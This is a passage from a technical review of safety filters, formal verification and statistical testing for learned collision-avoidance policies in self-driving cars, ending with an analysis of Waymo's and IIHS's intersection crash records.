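The usual test checks only one time step ahead, so it can reject an action too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 10 m/s, and the test lets the gap shrink by up to a fifth every 0.1 seconds. The ego vehicle covers 1 m per step, so it passes the test until the gap is down to 5 m. Braking to a halt at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 m, so by the time the filter rejects an action, no other action passes and the crash is unavoidable. A stricter setting would intervene earlier, but would also slow the car when the gap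 is harmless.

Xu and colleagues solve this by testing a complete stop instead of one step. From state $s$, their program predicts the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ that would follow if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. The barrier value is the smallest margin on the way:

$$H(s) = \min_t h(s_t).$$

If the smallest margin over the whole stop is non-negative now, braking always passes the test. After one step of braking, each vehicle is one step further through the same stop, so the smallest margin over the remaining steps cannot be lower than before. The filter therefore always has a permitted action, as long as the vehicles start from a safe state and behave as predicted.

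In simulations of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented every collision that the unsafe learned policies would have caused. Existing filters collided, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking far more often. However, the filter relies on the demanding assumption that every vehicle cooperates and shares its state and route over a radio link without delay or failure.

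### When every action is refused in mid-intersection

A car can nearly always wait at the stop line, but once it is turning it may have no safe place to stop. Suppose the ego vehicle is turning left at 5 m/s and its front bumper is 1 m into a conflict zone 2 m long. An oncoming car is 15 m from the zone at 10 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 3.1 m, across the other car's path. The oncoming driver, with a half-second reaction time and the same braking rate, needs 17.5 m to stop and hits it. If the ego vehicle instead accelerates at 2 m/s², it clears the zone in 0.9 seconds, well before the other car arrives.

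A fallback that always brakes would therefore turn a near miss into a crash. The designs handle this moment quite differently.

| Design | What it must know | What it checks together | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires and planner (2016) | Predicted path of each vehicle | One path against all vehicles | No fallback described |
| Model-checker mask (Bouton and colleagues) | Probabilities for each road user's next move | One car, one pedestrian and one obstacle | Takes the safest action |
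| Forecast mask (Isele and colleagues) | Positions and speeds | One manoeuvre against all vehicles | Waits at the line |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety | Speeds, routes, priority and braking limits | One pair | Brakes, unless it has priority or is ahead |
| Fallback-stop filter (Xu and colleagues) | Shared states and routes of all vehicles | Each pair, with all vehicles braking | Braking always passes |

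For the left turn, taking the safest action seems the best of these options because it allows the vehicle to accelerate. But the minimum over small scenes is too optimistic in the same way as the minimum over pairwise Q-functions, since it assumes the vehicle can escape each of the other vehicles with a different maneuver. A planner that checks a single path against all the other vehicles avoids this error. The next section covers whether pairwise guarantees can be combined.

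The fallback-stop filter may approve a turn whose planned stop lies in the middle of the intersection, because it assumes that the oncoming car will stop too. If a human driver keeps going instead, the cars crash as in the example. It would be safer to enter only when the car can clear the intersection whatever the others do, which is the condition that Kamran and colleagues put in their reward.

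Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, show the value of a fallback that can accelerate. They leave an existing driving policy unchanged and train a second network to correct its planned path. They estimate whether the original policy will stay safe from the current state, and whether some correction could bring the car back to a state from which that policy would stay safe. The correction switches on when the original policy looks unlikely to stay safe and recovery looks possible, and switches off once the original policy looks safe again.

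In one recorded scene, the ego vehicle was approaching a red light when a vehicle from the side pulled into its path. The original policy braked and crashed. The edited policy accelerated in three short bursts, the longest lasting 0.9 seconds, and passed with 53 cm to spare. Without either of the first two bursts, it crashed. A filter limited to braking could not have produced this response, although speeding up towards a red light is not a general solution, and the other vehicle followed a recorded path and could not react.

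The original policy hit something or left the road in 244 of 1,708 real driving scenes from the nuPlan collection. Editing the policy fixed 117 of these failures (48 percent) but caused 13 new ones among the 1,464 scenes that had been safe, so total failures fell by 43 percent, to 140. Ordinary retraining on the same dangerous scenes fixed nearly as many but caused failures in 593 scenes that had been safe. The method's guarantee covers only states from which the car can recover, and in practice two neural networks estimate which states those are. If they estimate that recovery is impossible, the correction stays off and the original policy keeps control.

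### Whether filters make cars timid

A filter based on worst-case assumptions will block some harmless actions. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the large gaps required by responsibility-sensitive safety to the response time, during which the rear car may still accelerate, and to cautious assumptions about braking. If the front car could brake infinitely hard, the 26 m gap in the example would grow to 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that assuming unlimited braking would bring traffic to a halt, and want regulators to set the limits. In a test on 100 cases at a four-way crossing, the filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) prevented every collision but also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely without it.

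The measured delays vary widely. In the experiment by Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, the mask made the learned car 52 percent slower with one other car and 28 percent slower with a car and a pedestrian. With only a pedestrian, the masked car was faster, probably because the unmasked one had to learn caution from a penalty that also discouraged it from moving. Guan and Li's correction was active only 1.2 percent of the time in scenes that were safe without it. In recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies of Xu and colleagues cut the median travel time by 14 percent compared with the human drivers, without a collision. That result depends on cars sharing their plans, so it is weak evidence about traffic where they don't.

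A policy can also learn to be more cautious when doing so has little downside. Isele and colleagues rewarded one policy for keeping its distance from other vehicles. In light traffic, it often waited a moment after the mask allowed it to go, while in heavy traffic it took the first gap. A fixed rule with a wider margin did much worse. It therefore seems sensible for the filter to enforce the smallest acceptable gap and for the policy to learn when to leave more.

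A hand-written safety layer can also allow too much risk. In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) combined a learned policy that sets a target speed with a planner that computes steering and acceleration for the next 1.6 seconds. When the time-to-collision falls below a threshold, the safety layer replaces the learned speed with a steady slowdown to zero. They tested the combination at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, with 3,000 runs per method.

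| Method | Success | Collisions | Off-road or out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 76.6% | 23.1% | 0.3% |
| Learning alone | 70.2% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| Planner and learning | 81.6% | 18.2% | 0.2% |

The paper partly attributes the planner's failures to excessive caution, but the planner alone rarely ran out of time, and nearly all of its failures were crashes. Adding learning helped because it chose better speeds. The planner and learning together took 38 milliseconds per decision, which was fast enough for real-time use.

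The collision rates are high partly because the other cars make no attempt to avoid crashes, and some crashes may be unavoidable. The safety layer is also weak. It changes the target speed but does not forbid any path, so it is not a hard constraint. When Rahmani and colleagues moved the trained system to a busy motorway merge, it crashed in 16.7 percent of runs, against 12.2 percent for the planner alone, and the learned policy alone left the road in every run. The speeds learned for the intersection hindered the planner at the merge.

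### Whether the policy comes to lean on the filter

A policy trained behind a perfect mask never crashes during training, so it never learns from a collision penalty. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues acknowledge that the learned values are inaccurate in states the mask prevents the car from reaching. This does no harm while the mask works. But if the sensors miss a car, the mask may permit acceleration, and a Q-function trained only to get across quickly includes no collision penalty that would favor braking.

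Leaving the filter off during training causes the opposite problem, because the policy then learns to control a car that behaves differently from the one it will control on the road. Rahmani and colleagues criticise earlier work for this and keep their filter on throughout training. They did not train a version without it, so their results do not show how much the choice matters.

Xu and colleagues use the barrier as a reward in the first phase of training, then as a filter that stays on while the policy is fine-tuned on new roads. The reward accounts for danger further ahead than the one-step reward of Xu and Alrifaee, which penalises a dangerous action only when a violation is imminent. The aim is a safer policy that needs the filter less often, and no collisions occurred during fine-tuning. An engineer can check whether the policy depends on the filter by counting how often the filter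 changes an action. The risk of such dependence is also a good reason to keep a pairwise collision reward in training, even with a filter in place.

### Assumptions about drivers and sensors

A better-trained policy does not help if the filter's forecast is wrong. The gap formula fails if the car ahead brakes harder than $b_{\max}$, and the car behind cannot know whether it will. Isele and colleagues assume that other drivers are not trying to cause a crash and behave roughly within the range seen before, and accept that this weakens their guarantee. If the ego vehicle cannot tell which way another car will turn, responsibility-sensitive safety requires it to respond to every possible route, which is safe but slow at a busy crossing.

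In simulation, the masked car of Bouton and colleagues had no collisions even with sensor errors, including missed detections and position errors of half a metre. But the recurrent networks that tracked hidden cars had been trained on data from the same simulator.

The model checker calculated its probabilities from the same kind of driver model that controlled the other cars in the simulations. The absence of collisions is good evidence that the calculation was right for those drivers, but much weaker evidence about a driver who looks at a phone and runs the stop sign, unless the model includes such drivers.

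## Verifying a learned collision-avoidance policy

Verifying a policy means showing, by proof or by bounded statistical evidence, that it meets a stated safety property, so the assessor has to choose the property first.

The strictest requirement is "no collision". In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, this is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{collision}$, where $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\neg$ means "not". No policy can guarantee this on a real road, because another driver can hit a parked car. In a model where nobody hits parked cars, a car that never moves satisfies it. To rule out that solution, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues use $\neg\text{collision}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{goal}$, where $\mathsf{U}$ means "until". The car must reach a goal 20 m from the intersection and avoid collisions until it gets there.

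"No collision that the ego vehicle could have avoided" is a fairer property, but it requires a definition of "could have avoided". Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a losing set, which contains every state from which a crash will follow whatever the car does. A policy has the property if it never takes the car into the losing set from outside. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use a simpler test for a self-driving truck. They call a crash unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s² to prevent it. The result depends on when they measure. A truck that is 7 m behind a car and closing at 10 m/s must brake at 7.1 m/s², but one second earlier, with a gap of 17 m, 2.9 m/s² would have been enough. An assessor should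 probably apply the test when the danger first became visible.

The third option is to specify a collision probability below $p$. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues combine this with their "until" formula and require a probability of success above 0.9999. Such a probability is meaningful only for a stated mix of traffic, because a policy that crashes once in 10,000 turns among attentive drivers may crash once in 100 among drivers who run red lights.

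### Why a high reward is not enough

Suppose a car earns 1 for each safe crossing and −1 for each crash. An average reward of 0.998 is close to the maximum of 1, but it means one crash in every 1,000 crossings.

A converged Q-function is also weak evidence that the policy is safe. Convergence means that further training barely changes the estimates, but training seldom updates the estimates for states the car rarely visits. Even the exact Q-function is not a crash probability, because discounting mixes how likely a crash is with how soon it comes. With a collision reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a certain crash 20 steps away has a value of −0.12, the same as a 12 percent chance of a crash now.

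Average safety costs can mislead in the same way. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026), wheeled robots learned to drive between obstacles, with a cost of 1 for every step spent too close to one. The policy with the lowest average cost, 1.17, collided in 4 percent of simulated runs, while another with a cost of 1.52 collided in 1.7 percent. This difference was smaller than the variation between training runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about those two policies, but ranking policies by cost does not replace counting collisions.

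### Model checking on a grid

If a scene has a finite number of states, a model checker can calculate the success probability of a policy $\pi$ without running any simulations. The calculation is the one behind the action mask, except that each update uses the action the policy really chooses instead of the safest one:

$$P(s) \leftarrow \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,P(s')$$

The main obstacle is the number of states. The scene that Bouton and colleagues solved, with one car and one pedestrian, already has about 23 million. If each added car had 793 states, as in their earlier grid, a second car would raise the total to about 19 billion and a third to 15 trillion. Halving the steps in both position and speed would also give each road user about four times as many states. For three road users, that multiplies the total by 64, to 1.5 billion.

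As with the mask, the result is only as reliable as the driver model. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues assume that the other driver always yields to a crossing pedestrian and deviates from a rule-based acceleration by at most 1 m/s², and that the ego vehicle knows in advance which way the other car will turn. They accept that the model must be conservative for the result to hold on real roads.

Rounding also introduces error. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues interpolate between grid points and suggest a stricter threshold to compensate, but they don't work out how much stricter. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, shows that this problem can occur in practice. He modelled a left turn at an intersection in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, and had it compute a set of actions that avoid every collision in the model. Then he deliberately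 used coarse settings, such as positions with one decimal place and sensor readings only every two time units. In simulations, the car took only approved actions but still came within the distance Gu had defined as unsafe. With finer settings, this did not happen in 100 simulations.

### Checking the reward itself

Gu also applies the model checker to the reward, before any training. The reward consists of three counters, for safety, progress and comfort, in that order of priority. A small state machine, called a reward automaton, controls them:

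- In normal driving, all three counters rise at the same rate.
- If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the safety counter falls and the other two stop, so the car cannot earn progress by driving dangerously.
- If the car is safe but moving away from its goal, the progress counter falls.
- If the car is safe and making progress but accelerates or turns too sharply, the comfort counter falls.

UPPAAL can then check whether statements about the automaton hold in every state of the model. One is that the automaton penalises safety whenever the car is too close to an obstacle. Another is that the weighted total of the counters never rises above zero while the car is in danger, so that progress and comfort cannot offset the safety penalty. In the left-turn experiment, these checks took less than 20 seconds and found weights that let the accumulated reward for progress outweigh the penalty for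 danger. Knox and colleagues found the same fault by hand in many published rewards.

The test on the weighted total seems too strict as published. After ten seconds of normal driving, each counter stands at 10, so the total is still positive when the danger begins, unless something resets the counters. Counting only the reward earned since the danger began would make more sense. The collision penalty also looks wrong. It divides the safety counter by a large number such as 100, which nearly wipes out a positive score but moves a negative one closer to zero, so a car that had already been in danger for a long time would raise its score by crashing.

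Still, checking the reward first seems well worth the small effort. Without a safety mask, training with the automaton took 20 episodes and 15 seconds, compared with 500 episodes and 311 seconds for an ordinary weighted reward. The checks show only that the reward has the intended ranking, so a policy trained on it could still drive unsafely. UPPAAL's set of collision-free actions, which took 35 seconds to compute, does guarantee safety, but only in a model where the other vehicles follow fixed paths and never react to the ego vehicle. The method also scales badly; in an earlier version of the tool, computing time grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

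### Bounds on a neural network

Reachability methods, like a grid, can cover infinitely many situations. They take a range of inputs and calculate a range that contains every output the network can produce from them.

A small invented network shows how splitting the input range can make a proof possible. Its input $x$ is a sensor reading between 0 and 2. Two hidden units compute $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-1)$, and the output is an acceleration of $h_1 - h_2$ in m/s². The task is to prove that the acceleration never exceeds 1.5 m/s². Since $h_1$ is between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ is between 0 and 1, the output must be between −1 and 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the limit. The true maximum is 1. The bound is too high because it combines the largest $h_1$ with the smallest $h_2$, and no single $x$ produces both. Splitting the input range into four equal parts tightens the bound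 enough. For $x$ between 1.5 and 2, $h_1$ is at most 2 and $h_2$ is at least 0.5, so the output is at most 1.5. The same limit holds in the other three parts, which completes the proof.

The number of parts grows exponentially in the worst case, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action, while an approximate method found 91 percent of them in 13 seconds.

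These single-decision proofs are the most mature kind. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied them to networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. At each of 133 places on a road, they took one clear image and one in fog, darkness or low sun, and bounded the steering for every blend of the two. The largest network had about 102,000 units. The proofs revealed a policy that looked acceptable at the tested conditions but had its worst case at an intermediate strength of the fog, darkness or low sun. The paper compares this method with driving all $10^{133}$ combinations of ten strengths at each place. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because checking ten strengths at one place at a time needs only 1,330 images, though it would still leave the strengths in between untested. The networks only steer, at a constant 20 mph, and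 the team excluded intersections, so the proofs do not cover when to yield.

He and colleagues went further and checked where the action would take the robot. They assumed a small error in every sensor reading and calculated guaranteed limits on the robot's speed and turning rate. They then simulated nine combinations of actions within those limits and checked each for a collision during the next control step. The limits are proven, but the collision check covers only a sample of the actions within them, and they state that it is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". Each state took 2.5 seconds to check, even though the team had limited the networks' hidden layers to 26 units to make verification possible.

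The check also rated 94 percent of states as safe even in simulated runs that ended in a collision. A car can make a long series of decisions that are each harmless on their own and still reach a state where no decision can prevent a collision.

### Proofs over the whole drive

Closed-loop reachability follows every possible state forward in time. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 to 22 m behind a slower car and closing at 4 to 5 m/s, and its policy brakes at 2 to 3 m/s² in all such states. One second later, the gap is between 16 and 19.5 m and the closing speed is between 1 and 3 m/s. These ranges form a new box of states, which the program feeds back into the policy to compute the next one, and so on. If no box contains a crash state, and at some step the new boxes all lie inside the previous ones, then later steps can't reach any new states and the policy is safe for all time.

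The boxes contain some impossible states, such as a 16 m gap with a closing speed of 1 m/s. Over many steps, these states can accumulate until a box includes a crash that no real car could reach. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean the policy is unsafe.

Kresse and colleagues proved that a trained controller would never let a car hit the one car it was following. They trained five controllers, each of which chooses one fixed action for each cell of a grid, and used failed proofs to find and change the cells responsible. Given only the definition of a crash, their program repaired and certified a controller in about 19 seconds. The certificate does not cover braking by the car ahead, the usual cause of a rear-end crash, because that car always drives at a constant speed in their setup.

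In another test by Kresse and colleagues, a controller for a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 random runs but failed certification, with a possible violation after three time steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to certify it. They can't tell whether the random runs had missed a real danger or the boxes were too large. All their systems have few variables, and they consider handling larger ones the most important open challenge.

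### Why a pair is easier to check

These methods are far from able to verify a policy for an intersection with 32 other vehicles, but they may be able to verify one for a single pair. Li and Czarnecki's safety network takes roughly 23 numbers as input for a pair, counting each of the seven route labels as one number. A network that takes the whole scene as input needs about 580. If a verifier split every input range in half once, it would have to check about 8 million parts for the pair and $10^{175}$ for the scene. Good verifiers split only where necessary, but the difference is still enormous.

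The pairwise network is also smaller, so a proof requires bounds on only 256 hidden units. The whole-scene network has more than 8,000, because it applies the same four layers to each of 32 vehicles. The pairwise network uses the same weights for every position in the list of vehicles, so one proof covers them all.

Some results proved for a pair of vehicles also hold for the full scene. Suppose a verifier proves that accelerating towards a crossing van always scores −0.5 or lower. The full score is the minimum over all pairs, so it is also −0.5 or lower, whoever else is on the road. But this doesn't prove that the car won't accelerate. Braking might score −0.1 with the van alone, and a taxi close behind might lower that to −0.8. If accelerating scores −0.5 and every other action scores −0.8 or lower, the car accelerates towards the van, although it would have braked with the van alone.

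### Why pairwise proofs do not add up

Suppose there are ten other vehicles and the ego vehicle gets past each with probability 0.99. If the risks are independent, it gets past all ten with probability

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90,$$

while the minimum over the pairs is 0.99. The car would crash on about one crossing in ten, and the minimum rule would put it at one in a hundred.

Independence is not essential to the argument. If $p_i$ is the probability of hitting vehicle $i$ under one and the same policy, then

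$$1 - \sum_i p_i \;\le\; \Pr(\text{no crash}) \;\le\; \min_i\,(1 - p_i).$$

Here the true probability is between 0.90 and 0.99, so the minimum is the best case. An assessor who needs a guarantee should add up the risks of all the pairs. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000 with ten vehicles, the risk for each pair has to stay below 1 in 100,000.

Even adding up the risks fails if each pair's probability assumes a different manoeuvre, as with the car squeezed between two others. The pairwise proof shows that for each other vehicle, some manoeuvre avoids it, but safety requires a single manoeuvre that avoids them all. A third road user can also make a proof inapplicable, for example when the proof assumes that an oncoming car will keep its speed but the car brakes for a cyclist.

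If an engineer tests one complete plan against each vehicle in turn, allowing that vehicle to do anything it might do for any reason, a plan that passes every pairwise check is safe in the full scene as modeled. Fewer plans pass, because each must allow for many things that drivers rarely do. Marzari and colleagues list as open the closely related question of when separate checks of several learning agents guarantee that the whole team is safe.

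### How many test runs are enough

Where proof is out of reach, an assessor can run the policy many times and count crashes. Li and Czarnecki's best model crashed in 3.6 percent of 1,000 episodes, or 36 times. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.036 \times 0.964}{1000}} \approx 0.006,$$

and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2.5 to 5 percent. For the whole-scene network, which crashed in 10.9 percent, it runs from about 9 to 13 percent. The two intervals are far apart, so luck in the choice of test episodes does not explain the improvement. The intervals do not cover luck in training, because another training run of the same design might produce a better or worse network.

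When there are no crashes, the standard error is zero and tells the assessor nothing. Instead, the assessor can work out how high the crash rate could be without making a clean record implausible. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Gu's 100 crash-free simulations only rule out crash rates above about 3 percent. The 10,000 crash-free runs of Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, but the team required a rate no higher than 1 in 10,000. A policy with that crash rate would complete 10,000 runs without a crash 37 percent of the time. Confirming the requirement by testing alone would take 30,000 crash-free runs, and the team acknowledges that collisions might appear with more simulations.

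Warner and colleagues' truck simulations took about 47 seconds each on a machine that rents for $1.20 an hour.

| Crash rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time on one machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 39 hours | $47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 16 days | $470 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.5 years | $47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4,500 years | $47 million |

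Showing that a policy's crash rate is below 1 in a million is practical for a car company, since it can split the runs across many machines. This takes 3 million runs if there are no crashes and about 4.7 million if there is one. If the engineers change the policy to fix the crash, they must start the count again, because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

Repeated testing can also make the results misleading. A policy that crashes in 3 of every 10,000 runs has a 5 percent chance of completing 10,000 test runs without a crash. If a team tests 20 such versions and reports only one that had no crashes, that result is very weak evidence that the policy is safe.

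### Searching for failures

Random testing spends nearly all its time on uneventful drives. Warner and colleagues tested two methods of searching for crashes on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks from Torc Robotics. In the test, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and an error in the truck's perception shifts the car's apparent position at every time step. The typical error grows with distance and is about 2 m lengthways at 50 m.

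The first method, adaptive stress testing, is itself reinforcement learning. The learner chooses the perception errors and earns a higher reward for errors that are likely under the noise model and lead to a crash. The second method trains a diffusion model, a network that generates new examples by gradually removing noise. The program keeps the 30 percent of error sequences that bring the truck closest to the car, retrains the model on them, and repeats.

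| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Crashes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | none | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | 9 runs (3%) |

The paper does not give a speed-up factor, but the counts imply a minimum. Random testing produced no crashes in 2,000 runs, which puts its crash rate below about 0.15 percent, so the diffusion model found crashes at least 20 times as often. If the model's training runs are included, the factor is still about 17. For adaptive stress testing, the factor is over 600.

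The 94.6 percent is how often the truck crashes when an opponent picks the errors, and neither that figure nor the other is the truck's overall crash rate. The opponent's errors were far less likely under the noise model than the diffusion model's. Adaptive stress testing also tended to find the same kind of crash repeatedly, so a team that fixed this one pattern might conclude that the planner was safe when other patterns remained. The diffusion model was slower but found more varied and more plausible crashes. By the braking test described earlier, four of its nine crashes were unavoidable and five were the planner's fault.

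### Oversampling rare events

An assessor can also oversample dangerous scenes and reweight the results, as in training. This method is called importance sampling. If scene $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ in the test, and $c$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate over $n$ test scenes is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}.$$

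Suppose a driver runs the red light on 1 crossing in 1,000, and the ego vehicle only ever crashes with such drivers. If every test scene includes one, 3,000 runs without a crash show that the ego vehicle crashes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these scenes, which is fewer than 1 crash in a million crossings overall. Showing this with randomly sampled crossings would take 1,000 times as many runs.

Both assumptions can be wrong. If drivers run the light on 1 crossing in 100, the true bound is ten times higher. And if the ego vehicle sometimes hits cars that are turning legally, the test can't reveal it, because it never includes such cars.

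The second error can happen even when a program chooses the scenes. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a mathematical test problem with three separate regions of failure. One existing method missed the third region while adapting its samples, so its estimate of the failure probability was biased. An assessor can reduce this risk by drawing some scenes from ordinary traffic and starting the search several times from different places. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000 with fairly small samples, but in numerical examples rather than in traffic.

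### From the simulator to the road

He and colleagues ran their best policy on a real robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. The collision rate was 8 percent over 500 trials, compared with 1.7 percent in simulation. The share of states that passed their safety check barely changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 percent. The simulated collision rate is imprecise because it came from few runs, but the safety check probably doesn't capture what changed, since its result stayed almost the same while collisions increased. They attribute the drop in performance to sensor noise and motor delays, among other things.

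The noise model for the truck scores the error at each time step separately, so it assigns an extremely low probability to a long run of errors in the same direction. But a real sensor that misjudges a car's position may well keep misjudging it in the same way for a second or more, so some crashes that look nearly impossible under the model could be fairly common.

Verification results also depend on the simulator's physics. Lane changes are instantaneous in Li and Czarnecki's simulator, so neither a proof nor a million collision-free runs in it would cover a car that is halfway between two lanes.

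### A checklist for an assessor

The order matters, because a failure at one step can make the later ones a waste of time.

1. Write down the property, with the starting positions, the time allowed and a number. For a left turn, it might be that the car completes the turn without a collision in all but 1 in a million attempts. Requiring it to complete the turn rules out a policy that stays at the line.
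2. List the drivers that the traffic model includes and how common each kind is. Compare the frequencies with recorded traffic, and look for behaviour that the model treats as impossible, such as an oncoming driver who speeds up during the turn.
3. Check the policy against one vehicle at a time, for each type of route. These checks are cheap and can often be proofs. Include a car ahead that brakes hard.
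4. Search for scenes with several vehicles in which every pair passes and the whole scene fails. A car ahead with another close behind is a good place to start, followed by streams of traffic from both sides. Add up the risks of the pairs instead of taking the minimum.
5. Repeat the worst scenes with perception errors. Hide a vehicle, shift one by 2 m for several seconds, and try light fog as well as thick fog.
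6. Drive some of the same scenes on a closed track, with soft dummy vehicles where a crash is possible. Compare stopping distances, delays and near misses with the simulator's predictions. If they disagree, correct the simulator and go back to step 2.

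## Safety records of driverless cars at intersections

Thousands of driverless taxis now cross public intersections, so simulation results can be compared with records from real roads. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the only large record that includes mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

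Over that distance, they had 15 crashes with other vehicles at intersections in which someone reported an injury. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 404, a 96 percent reduction. They had 12 such crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, compared with an expected 241. Both counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

Waymo's cars had one intersection injury crash per 18 million miles, compared with one per 670,000 miles for the human benchmark. Intersection crashes make up 39 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only about 8 percent of Waymo's. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, which fell by only 48 percent.

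### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods its staff have published in peer-reviewed papers, and offers the underlying data for download. The human crash rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32 percent of them are not reported to police, and it weights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

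The correction for unreported crashes makes little difference at intersections. Without it, the expected number would fall from 404 to about 275, and the reduction would still be 95 percent. The airbag figures have no such correction and lead to the same conclusion. They also help answer the objection that many robotaxis travel empty and so have nobody on board to injure. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

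The benchmark does not adjust for time of day. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than attentive human driving.

### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They are not fully independent of Waymo, which lists the institute among its research partners and is the source of their mileage figures for the cars. But they chose their own human benchmark and judged the crashes themselves.

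The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including minor ones that drivers would not normally report to the police. Teoh and colleagues read 736 of these reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash, disregarding the expensive sensors and the company's involvement. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Of the 64, 23 were T-bone or angle crashes, the types most typical of intersections.

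| Comparison | Type of crash | Driverless cars | Expected of humans | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Intersection, with injury | 15 | 404 | 96% (94 to 98) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Intersection, with airbag | 12 | 241 | 95% (91 to 97) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | T-bone or angle, reportable to police | 23 | 59 | 61% (41 to 74) |

The intervals in the first two rows come from treating each crash count as a Poisson variable, and they leave out any error in the benchmark.

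The gap between 61 and 96 percent comes partly from definitions, since a T-bone crash can happen at a driveway, and partly from underreporting, since Teoh and colleagues did not correct for crashes that human drivers fail to report. Severity probably matters too. In their data, T-bone and angle crashes fell by less than crashes overall, so they make up 36 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes, compared with 29 percent for human drivers. In Waymo's injury data, intersection crashes fell by far more than crashes overall. Both can be true if Waymo's cars still get into side collisions fairly often but rarely into ones that injure anyone.

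The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.6 without the correction for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urban area, including Oakland. Without that correction, the two benchmarks agree to within a few percent in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo would expect human drivers to have. In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had spared at least 841 people from injury. Using the lower human crash rate for San Francisco, with the same correction for unreported crashes, would reduce that number to about 440 and the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 to 71 percent. The lower rate is probably too low for a fleet that drives mostly in dense districts, so the true figures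 are likely between the two estimates. An inflated benchmark is a much less plausible explanation for the intersection result, because the benchmark would have to be 27 times too high.

Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment "safe", and that their results apply only to Waymo. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same data, 17 of which were T-bone or angle crashes. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate.

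### Turning and crossing

Because mileage data are missing, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares the mix of crash types instead. Across all companies' driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share for human drivers. This is consistent with the large reduction in Waymo's data, although the mix of crash types doesn't measure crash rates.

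The finding depends on a language model that sorted the crashes by reading the companies' descriptions. As a check, Jang used the reports' coded fields instead to count every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The automated cars' share of such crashes was still lower, at 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share, but the ratio rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which the automated cars drive. The finding is therefore only suggestive. Routing could also contribute to it, because a robotaxi that avoids difficult left turns will have fewer crashes in them without being any better at turning.

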